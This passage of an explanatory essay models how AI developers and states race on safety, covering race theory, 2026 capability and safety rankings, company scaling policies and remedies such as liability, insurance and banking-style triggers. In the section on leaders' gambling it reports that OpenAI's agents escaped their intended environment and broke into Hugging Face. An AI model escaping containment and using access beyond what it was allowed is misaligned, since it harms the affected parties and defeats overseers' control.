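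A lead is much less reassuring when both states' tests are dangerous. The laggard then takes no precautions if it is 0.5 or 1 behind, and winning doesn't protect the leader from the consequences. Both states also take less care because each state's precautions partly benefit its rival. The risk is still highest in a tie.

The rest of the disagreement arises because the models give tied states different options. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the race is decided once, and a state can always gain a little by cutting safety a little. Tied states gain the most from doing so. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, tied states can use a version of the technology they understand well, try again if it fails, or wait in the hope of mastering the technology first. In the worked case, using a more powerful version would raise their risk of disaster from 1%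 to 11%, which is too large an increase to be worthwhile.

A race is closer to the first kind if the technology advances through many small releases and each skipped test saves a few days. It is closer to the second if a weaker state could deploy the technology early and crudely, with some chance of success. A single race might include both dangers, with the leader hurrying because a rival is close and the laggard because it is too far behind. No experiment or historical study has tested these models against each other. The AI-race experiment can't show which is right, because its setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk.

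### When nobody knows who is ahead

Competitors often know their own strength better than their rivals'. If each state in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues knows only its own capability, weaker states take less care because they suspect they are behind. If everyone's capabilities are revealed, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, but states that turn out to be close cut more corners. In one set of calculations, with an enmity of 0.9, revealing capabilities reduces the overall risk if *m* is below about 6 and increases it if *m* is higher.

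Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race to build long-range missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up instead of giving up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

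The episode shows that a state can act like a laggard even when it is ahead. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after it knew it was ahead, so fear of being behind can't explain the whole buildup. Missile counts also don't measure how many safety precautions it skipped.

The atomic bomb project is a similarly complicated case. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the United States accepted risks early in the project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight. By then, momentum, secrecy and the war with Japan may have mattered more than the race.

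### Racing at a loss without being behind

Competitors can have reason to join a race they expect to harm them even if none of them is behind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes a disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

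In an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that firms keep racing because their rivals are racing too. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose five equal firms are racing for a prize worth 100, and there is a 50% chance that the race ends in a disaster in which every firm loses 150. Even the firm that reaches AGI first loses 25 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25). If one firm drops out and the danger stays the same, that firm loses 75 on average. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of being first, so its average loss is only 65 (0.2 × 50 − 75 = −65). Each firm therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

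The example depends on one firm's withdrawal having little effect on the danger. The firm would do better to drop out if that lowered the chance of disaster by more than about seven percentage points. An effect that large is more likely when there are only two or three competitors, or when one firm is much more reckless than the rest. In the one-decision example, by contrast, there would be no disaster at all if the laggard waited.

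Willingness to race at a negative expected value is therefore poor evidence of desperation. Firms in this position should also welcome a rule that slowed them all equally, whereas a hostile laggard would reject any rule that preserved the leader's advantage. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that they would wait under such uncertainty. Tan models the race as a contest to move first, which can give both states a reason to hurry even if neither is behind.

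### Letting a rival go first

A competitor may also prefer to let its rival take the first risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. The system may be unsafe, and private tests don't always detect the problem. Releasing the system shows everyone whether it is safe. The two systems use similar technology, so if one firm's system fails, the other firm learns that its own may be unsafe too.

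Suppose there is a 70% chance that both firms' systems are safe and a 30% chance that neither is. A firm that releases its system now earns 10 this year if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays 30 in damages and withdraws it. Next year, the market for a safe system is worth 10 to each firm if they released their systems at the same time. If one firm released earlier, it takes 2 from the other.

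One firm expects its rival to release now. If it also releases now, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 this year and 0.7 × 10 = 7 next year, a total of 5. If it waits, it avoids any damages and enters next year only if the rival's system proves safe. Its expected payoff is then 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so it waits. If the first firm to release took 4 from the latecomer instead of 2, waiting would be worth only 4.2, and the firm would release immediately.

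Competition can therefore cause too little early deployment as well as too much. Choi and colleagues compare what the two firms do with what would maximize their combined profits. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, the firms may release it too early because each wants the advantage of being first. When it is more dangerous, they may hold back too much because each hopes to learn from the other. When it is very dangerous, neither releases it, which also maximizes their combined profits.

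When competing firms use similar technology, each can learn more from the other's experience, which is a reason to wait. But similarity also makes it more likely that the rival has a safe product whenever one's own product is safe, so being first matters more. Choi and colleagues find that, on balance, greater similarity makes premature release more likely. A firm may also release early only because it expects its rival to, even though both would have waited if each had expected the other to wait.

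Neither firm in this model starts behind, but the reasoning suggests that a follower can benefit from watching the leader's mistakes and entering once the danger is clearer. This requires that the follower survive those mistakes and that the leader be able to withdraw the product. Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe system does no further harm once its owner withdraws it, which may be reasonable for a faulty product but not for a war or an uncontrollable pathogen. In the race that Stafford and colleagues model, the first disaster ends the game for both states, so a laggard that waits can learn only from its own research.

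## Do today's trailing AI developers and states have reason to gamble?

In late 2026 the strongest public AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, the leading Chinese developers and xAI (the maker of Grok, now owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX) were behind them. A reckless bet is worthwhile for a trailing developer only if it expects second place to be worth little, can leave much of the damage to others, and has a better chance of catching up through the bet than through safer methods. No trailing developer clearly meets all three conditions, and the last is the hardest to meet because copying the leaders has worked so well.

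### Who is behind, and by how much

The table below compares developers' capability scores with their safety ranks. The capability scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, an independent comparison of models, as of early November 2026. They are plain averages over finance, business strategy, law, medicine, engineering and economics. The safety ranks come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies.

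| Developer | Model | Average capability score | Safety rank (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 1st |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 2nd |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 54 | 4th |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 | Not rated |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 48 | 7th |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8 Max | 43 | 5th or 6th |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 41 | 8th |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 40 | 5th or 6th |

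Google came third for safety. The table omits Google because the comparison by field covered only one of its smaller models, but its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the same firm's general index in late October. DeepSeek's entry is also a smaller model, so the table probably understates what DeepSeek can do. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models later in November.

Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

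The size of the gap depends on the measure. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it came third in the general ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), only three points below the top. Government testing in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much wider gap in hacking. The most capable American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. So a government worried about cyberwar has more reason to feel behind than a company selling office software.

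Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index in July, up from two in early June. When ordinary work produces such rapid gains, a developer a few points behind has a fair chance of catching up without taking extra risk.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer attempting a comeback. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's delay, Musk promised in November 2025 that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. He gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence. It was due in the first quarter of 2026 and had still not appeared in early December. On 10 November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, but he thought Grok 5 might overtake it in two or three months.

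Musk's plan relies on very large models. In April xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and one with 10 trillion. It also planned to train Grok 5 on 25 years of SpaceX's data, and its engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the training software. This is a bold technical bet, but SpaceX's shareholders bear the loss if the models disappoint. xAI would be gambling at other people's expense only if it also released the models without proper checks.

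### How much is second place worth?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line. A breakthrough gives its developer an advantage for a while, but rivals soon learn from it, and customers switch between models according to price and convenience. If they are right, second place is worth almost as much as first, and a trailing developer would be foolish to risk much to take the lead.

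The main objection is that AI might start to improve itself, so that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Their case looked stronger in May than it does now because, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The announcement doesn't prove that leads will compound, but a developer's willingness to gamble depends on what it believes. A trailing developer that expects the leader to pull away for good has more reason to take risks now, while it still has a chance.

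SpaceX has an unusual reason to be content with second place in AI, because Anthropic, one of the leaders, is paying it. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) describes a contract under which Anthropic rents computing power that SpaceX built for its own AI work. SpaceX stands to receive more than $40 billion over the life of the deal, while its AI operations lost over $6 billion last year. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* adds that the rent, $15 billion a year until May 2029, nearly equals the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's space and internet businesses combined.

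A company desperate to win would probably not rent its chips to the favorite. SpaceX told investors that the capacity was unused and could be reassigned to its own projects, so it can still compete harder later. For now, if an AI disaster led governments to shut down large models, SpaceX would lose a good part of its income, whoever caused the disaster.

Meta also has ways to do well without leading overall. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the company's October model as the leader for "personal and professional agents", which carry out tasks for a user. That is Meta's own assessment, but Artificial Analysis gave the model's larger version the same score as GPT-6 Astra in business strategy. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, which doesn't require the best model.

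A small developer with no other business is in a weaker position. It may be unable to pay for its next model if investors decide that it has lost, and rivals are unlikely to rent computers from it. By this test, the companies with the most reason to gamble are ones that rarely appear in rankings of frontier developers.

### Do trailing developers take less care?

The safety ratings seem at first to fit the theory. The three companies with the best models also received the three highest safety scores. On a scale where an A is worth 4, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

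The pattern does not hold among the trailing companies. Alibaba and Z.ai trail xAI in capability but ranked above it for safety. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta was taking more care than xAI even though it was slightly further behind. In July, soon after the panel stopped collecting evidence, Meta's best model scored 51 on the general capability index and xAI's scored 54.

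The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. But xAI's habits seem to be older than its present troubles. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, when Artificial Analysis ranked the model first in the world, and didn't publish a safety report until a month later. Company culture explains this better than desperation does. xAI has also shown some sign of improvement since the panel finished collecting evidence in June. In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) reported that a September release came with new safety features.

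A company's size and country also affect its grade. A company can raise its grade by publishing a safety framework, commissioning outside tests and protecting whistleblowers, which are all easier for a large company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published no framework, and the reviewers thought these companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. The grades are also the judgments of seven experts recruited by an organization that campaigns against unregulated AI development. With only nine companies, nobody can separate the effect of being behind from these other differences.

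A more informative test would be whether a company becomes less careful as it falls behind. The best-documented cases of companies loosening their safety commitments come mainly from the leaders. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. xAI and DeepSeek aren't on the institute's list, but they had made fewer promises in the first place.

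The leaders also face some of the harshest accusations of gambling. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved enough of the safety problem to keep growing at full speed for much longer. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its development in August after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Models of close races describe a leader that hurries because rivals are close better than the idea of a desperate laggard does.

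### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains how the company replaced that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

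The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving only "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had sharply accelerated AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | Safeguards of rivals with highly capable models | What Anthropic promises |
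|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | None has or will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Level or behind | Strong at every rival | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Level or behind | Weak at one or more rivals | No promise to delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, it promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Suppose it is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, it can spend up to four months on safety work. After that the promise lapses, even if the work is unfinished.

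When Anthropic is behind, it has a duty to delay only if it has "strong evidence" that all the relevant rivals are being careful. A single careless rival near the frontier is therefore enough to remove the duty, and so is a lack of information, which Anthropic admits will often be the case. Other promises still hold, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and the publication of risk reports. In April, the company also clarified in the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, so the policy permits Anthropic to continue when it is behind but does not require it to.

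Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If criminals could get the same help from a rival's model, pausing would protect few people. But each new AI system adds its own risk of escaping its developer's control. If two developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing such a disaster, the total risk would be 9.75%, and either could cut it to 5% by stopping alone.

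Anthropic's rule can keep rivals from abandoning strong safeguards, but it does little to make them adopt them. Suppose two equally advanced companies followed it. If both had strong safeguards and each could see the other's, the rule would stop either from dropping them, but it wouldn't require either to delay if both had weak safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a different exception. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

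This exception applies whether OpenAI is leading or trailing. A trailing OpenAI could relax its safeguards nearly as far as a careless leader had, but it could not gain ground by becoming the most careless developer, as a gambler would want to. The weakness is that OpenAI judges its own compliance. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisers.

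These policies are little evidence about developers without similar rules, and they only partly show how companies behave under pressure. In the same days that Anthropic weakened its pledge, it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the department stopped using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic refused even though doing so lost it business and gave a rival an opening.

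### What the owners could lose

A wealthy owner has reason to stop a trailing developer from taking reckless risks. If Grok caused a serious accident, SpaceX could lose government contracts and customers unrelated to AI, and Meta has an enormous advertising business to protect. These other businesses discourage gambling, as a bank's franchise value does. But this deterrent is weaker than it seems, because a parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the value of any company.

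A high valuation offers less protection against reckless gambles, particularly when a start-up is losing. Suppose investors value a start-up at $20 billion because they think it has a 20% chance of being worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its owners have $20 billion to lose from a scandal. If a rival pulls ahead and the chance falls to 1%, they have only $1 billion to lose. A reckless product that offered a 5% chance of reaching $100 billion would now be worth $5 billion to them, even if it was likely to bankrupt the company.

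Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial companions, shows how the money available to people a start-up may have harmed can shrink. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Families sued it over the deaths of users who were minors, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, Futurism reported that month. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of $1 billion, subject to a court's approval.

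In the United States, bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company and makes the claimants wait with its other creditors. Secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings are paid first. A court can let a buyer take the business free of most old claims, which are then paid from the sale proceeds. If, hypothetically, $20 million were left for $100 million of claims, each claimant would get 20 cents on the dollar. Claimants can recover more if there is insurance or a richer defendant. Several families had also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024.

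The service will keep running under its new owner. The company says users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. TechSpot reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. A business can therefore survive while people with claims against its former owner receive only part of what they are owed.

None of this shows that Character.AI was gambling for resurrection. The deaths came before the bankruptcy, and there is no good evidence that the company took extra risks to recover. In late 2025 it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which looks more like the caution of the average distressed bank.

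### Would a government cover the losses?

The American government has refused to promise AI companies a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for data centers. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted such guarantees.

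By Sacks's reasoning, a trailing company has the least hope of rescue because it is the easiest to replace. A leading company might expect a rescue whatever officials say. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, in remarks quoted by Axios, that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters." A government that believes this would find it hard to let its best developer collapse. If the expectation of a rescue makes any company reckless, it will probably be one near the front.

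China supports its developers more directly, and in 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. State investment makes it cheaper for a company to compete, but the state shares in the profits as well as the losses, so the company has less reason to take bad bets than it would under a guarantee that covers only its losses. State investment also doesn't settle who would compensate the victims of an accident.

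### What a trailing state can do instead

China is the most important trailing state, and its leaders have several alternatives to cutting corners. The conduct of Chinese companies shows what is possible, but it is only indirect evidence of what the state has chosen, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI make many of their own decisions.

Skipping safety work is a slow way to close a seven-month gap. Suppose an American developer takes six months to produce each new model, including one month of safety testing. A Chinese rival that works at the same speed but skips the testing would gain one month with each model, so it would need seven models, or almost three years, to catch up. Skipping tests also wouldn't supply the advanced chips and capital that Arbel and Tokson think much of the American lead used to depend on.

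Copying is much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the approach successfully. Developers can also copy through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the matter, but its figures suggest copying on a large scale.

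American developers copy as well. OpenAI built its early success on a design that Google had published, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer R1.

Copying the leader is nearly the opposite of what the theory of gambling predicts. A laggard that wants a wider spread of outcomes should try something the leader isn't doing, as in Cabral's research race. A copier gives up some chance of overtaking the leader in return for a good chance of staying close, which is sensible if second place is valuable. Copying would be much less appealing if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to build self-improving AI would stay ahead forever.

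Copying can still be dangerous, because a developer can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into computer systems. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how well those safeguards would have worked. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, which the testers took as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself.

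Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, within days of its launch. Many Chinese developers do this. Giving a model away can win users for a company that can't charge as much as the leaders, and it puts pressure on the leaders' prices. Open release is irreversible, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Most of the harm from misuse would fall on people outside the company, so open release meets one of the conditions for gambling. But it benefits the developer in ordinary circumstances, not only if a long shot succeeds. Epoch AI calculates that the best open models in 2026 are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones.

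Bargaining could also serve a state that is behind, as long as the agreement did not freeze the leader's advantage. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The proposal shows an interest in shaping the rules, but it isn't evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. Bessent told an interviewer that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In the remarks Axios quotes, he cited no offer that China had rejected.

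American officials often sound more desperate than one would expect from the leading country. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what people want). Such statements may give Chinese leaders reason to expect harsh treatment if they lose, which would increase the enmity that makes a trailing state willing to risk a shared disaster. But Arbel and Tokson doubt that even a very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. If Chinese leaders agree, they should expect their country to survive losing the race.

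A state that relies on copying its rival's models would destroy something it uses if it sabotaged the rival's AI project. Sabotage would make most sense for a state that thought it was about to lose permanently and could no longer catch up by copying. Arbel and Tokson warn that such a state might even attack first with the weapons it already has. The cases they describe involve theft and imitation, and none involves one country damaging another's AI project. But successful sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

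## What would stop a trailing competitor from gambling?

Some remedies for reckless gambling increase the gambler's losses if the gamble fails, some make ordinary defeat more bearable, and others let someone else prevent the gamble. Most work against only some competitors.

| What the remedy changes | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A failed gamble costs the gambler more | Capital requirements, shareholder liability, insurance, damages | Weak against anyone who cannot pay |
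| The owners lose control before they become desperate | Early closure of weak banks | Needs a warning sign that does not come too late |
| Defeat costs less | Second prizes, buyouts, shared profits | Can reward dangerous competitors |
| The gap between competitors widens or narrows | Technical aid, export controls | Partial success can be worse than none |
| The gamble itself is restricted | Common rules, audits | Must bind every serious competitor |

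### Making losers pay

A capital requirement forces owners to keep more of their own money at risk. In the earlier example of a bank that owes 100, the owners refuse the bad bet if their stake is above 8.75, so a requirement of just over 8% of assets would prevent the bet.

The requirement has to be in force before the bank suffers losses. If the bank's assets have already fallen to 95, the owners would need to add 13.75 to restore that stake, and 5 of it would only cover the shortfall between the bank's assets and its debts. They would rather add nothing and take the bet. Capital is also expensive, and Hellmann and colleagues found that a strict requirement can lower a bank's future profits, which are another reason for its owners to be cautious. They recommend combining the requirement with a limit on the interest banks may offer depositors.

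Extended liability has the same effect without making owners pay in advance. Suppose the owners of the bank with assets of 95 must cover up to 10 of its unpaid debts. Waiting costs them 5. Betting gives them a one-in-five chance of keeping 30 and otherwise costs them 10, an average loss of 2, so they still bet. If they must cover up to 20, betting costs them 10 on average, so they wait.

The New England marriage reforms suggest that bankers are more careful when their own wealth is at risk, but collecting from them after a failure can be hard. The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that receivers of failed national banks recovered only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. A similar rule could make a parent company liable for its AI subsidiary, which would matter for a developer like xAI. It would have little effect at a start-up whose owners have few other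 assets.

With compulsory insurance, an insurer can pay for harm that the insured firm cannot. Shavell favors it over minimum asset requirements when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because they can then charge careless ones more. If insurers cannot observe this, insurance may make customers less careful by removing what little they had to lose. A minimum asset requirement avoids that problem but can shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

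American nuclear power offers the closest precedent. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each therefore has a financial reason to worry about the least careful of the others. A pool of AI developers could give the leaders a similar reason to monitor those who are behind. But the law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the size of the pool, so the arrangement does little to make operators account for damage beyond that amount.

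Courts could also make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing harm too large for any court to compensate. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. The smaller accident happens only one time in a hundred, so a court would have to add $10 billion to the award to charge the developer for that expected harm.

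A company that could pay such an award would expect to lose $101 million by releasing the system, instead of little more than $1 million. A trailing start-up with $1 billion would expect to lose only about $10 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Weil therefore combines the idea with compulsory insurance. The method also depends on smaller accidents having the same causes as the catastrophe, and on courts being able to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

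The threat of damages can't deter a developer from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue, pay or run a court. The developer would die too, which is already a worse penalty than any fine. Insurance doesn't help, because an insurer that would also perish would never have to pay the claims and so has no reason to charge for the risk. Only a cost due in advance, such as a fee set by a regulator, could affect the developer's decision. That requires an authority that can collect it, and no court or regulator can make a great power pay.

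### Acting before the temptation peaks

After the thrift crisis, Congress tried to make supervisors act while a bank's owners still had something to lose. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 created prompt corrective action, a system that imposes more restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. The table shows a simplified version based on capital as a share of total assets. Banks must also meet ratios that account for the riskiness of their loans.

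| Capital as a share of assets | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| 3% to 4% | It must submit a plan to raise capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Below 3% | Supervisors must go further, for instance by forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| 2% or less, counting only tangible equity | Supervisors must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

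The early restrictions prevent the rapid growth and generous dividends that the reckless thrifts had used. The final step is the most important because it requires supervisors to take over a bank while it still has a little capital, before it becomes insolvent. It also limits their freedom to delay.

Banks seem to have responded at first. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that American banks raised their capital ratios after the law took effect, including banks that already met the minimum, and did not offset this by making riskier loans. But the economy was also recovering in those years, and distressed banks had been reducing their debts even before the law, so it is hard to say how much of the change the law caused.

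The system did much less to limit losses in the next crisis. If supervisors closed banks that still had capital worth 2% of their assets, failures should cost the insurer almost nothing, but Correia and colleagues found an average cost of 23% of assets. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the triggers had not prevented widespread losses, largely because capital falls late in a bank's decline. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when its depositors fled in March 2023, although its unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity.

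An equivalent for AI developers would first need a substitute for the capital ratio, which measures how much a bank's owners still have to lose. Two candidates are how many months a developer can survive without new investment, and how its cash and insurance compare with the harm its systems could plausibly do. These would be better measures than rank in a capability table, because some developer is always last and Meta's safety grade improved while it was behind. Inspectors could also track whether a developer was shortening tests, losing safety staff or leaving known faults unrepaired.

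The restrictions could then tighten in steps. A developer with a dangerous model and six months of money left might need outside approval before each release. One with two months left might have to hand its models to a custodian. Companies' own safety frameworks mostly base their requirements on how dangerous a model is rather than on the company's finances. Anthropic's promise to delay even works in the opposite direction from the banking rules, since it requires less when the company falls behind.

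News that a developer had crossed such a trigger could frighten off the investors who might have saved it. A developer approaching the last trigger would also have a reason to gamble before it lost control, so the earlier triggers would need to remove its means of gambling. A trailing state has no supervisor to enforce such triggers.

### Making defeat less bad

The laggard in the one-decision technology race deploys its system at an enmity of 0.6. If defeat became less painful and enmity fell below about 0.37, the laggard would wait, even without punishment or laboratory inspections.

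The simplest way to soften defeat is to offer a prize for second place. Liu asks how an organizer with a fixed budget should divide it between winner and loser, in a version of the race where the laggard also has some chance of finishing first. Suppose the leader has a success rate of 0.3 in any year and the laggard 0.1. Under Liu's condition, the winner should then get everything if the budget is less than five years of one contestant's running costs. If the budget is larger, the winner should get only slightly more than the loser.

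A small budget can't keep both contestants in the race forever, so the organizer sets a large gap between the prizes to make catching up worthwhile. If the budget equals six years of costs, an almost equal split lets even the trailing contestant expect to cover its costs, so it never quits.

The organizer in Liu's model wants a quick success and wants the laggard to stay in, but doesn't necessarily want it to be cautious. The laggard keeps choosing the risky move even when the prizes are almost equal, because it loses nothing by it and any difference in prizes makes catching up worthwhile. But with nearly equal prizes it has very little to gain, so in practice a small penalty for recklessness could be enough to stop it. The second prize also goes only to a contestant that is still competing, so someone who wanted the laggard to stop gambling might prefer to pay it to leave.

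A merger or buyout can give a trailing competitor a way out of an expensive race that doesn't depend on a long shot. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had raised about $1.5 billion, and reportedly paid it around $650 million, mostly to license its models. The deal gave Inflection's leaders and investors a way out of the race.

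Buying out a trailing competitor costs more when its owners expect to gain more from gambling. The losing start-up described earlier was worth only $1 billion if it behaved well, but a buyer would have to offer its owners more than the $5 billion they could expect from a reckless product. Regular buyouts at such prices would encourage companies to become dangerous so that somebody would buy them. Mergers also reduce competition, so an antitrust authority might block them.

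Sharing the winner's profits is the most closely studied version of the idea. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity.

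The clause's effect depends on the share of the prize the winner gives away, τ, and on how much the competitors dislike the causes that receive it. Bova and colleagues call this dislike donation enmity, *d*, and measure it on the same scale as enmity. When *d* is 0, a donation is as good to a firm as winning the money itself, and when *d* is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

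| Leader's lead is 0.3, original enmity is 0.6 | No clause | Half the prize given away |
|---|---|---|
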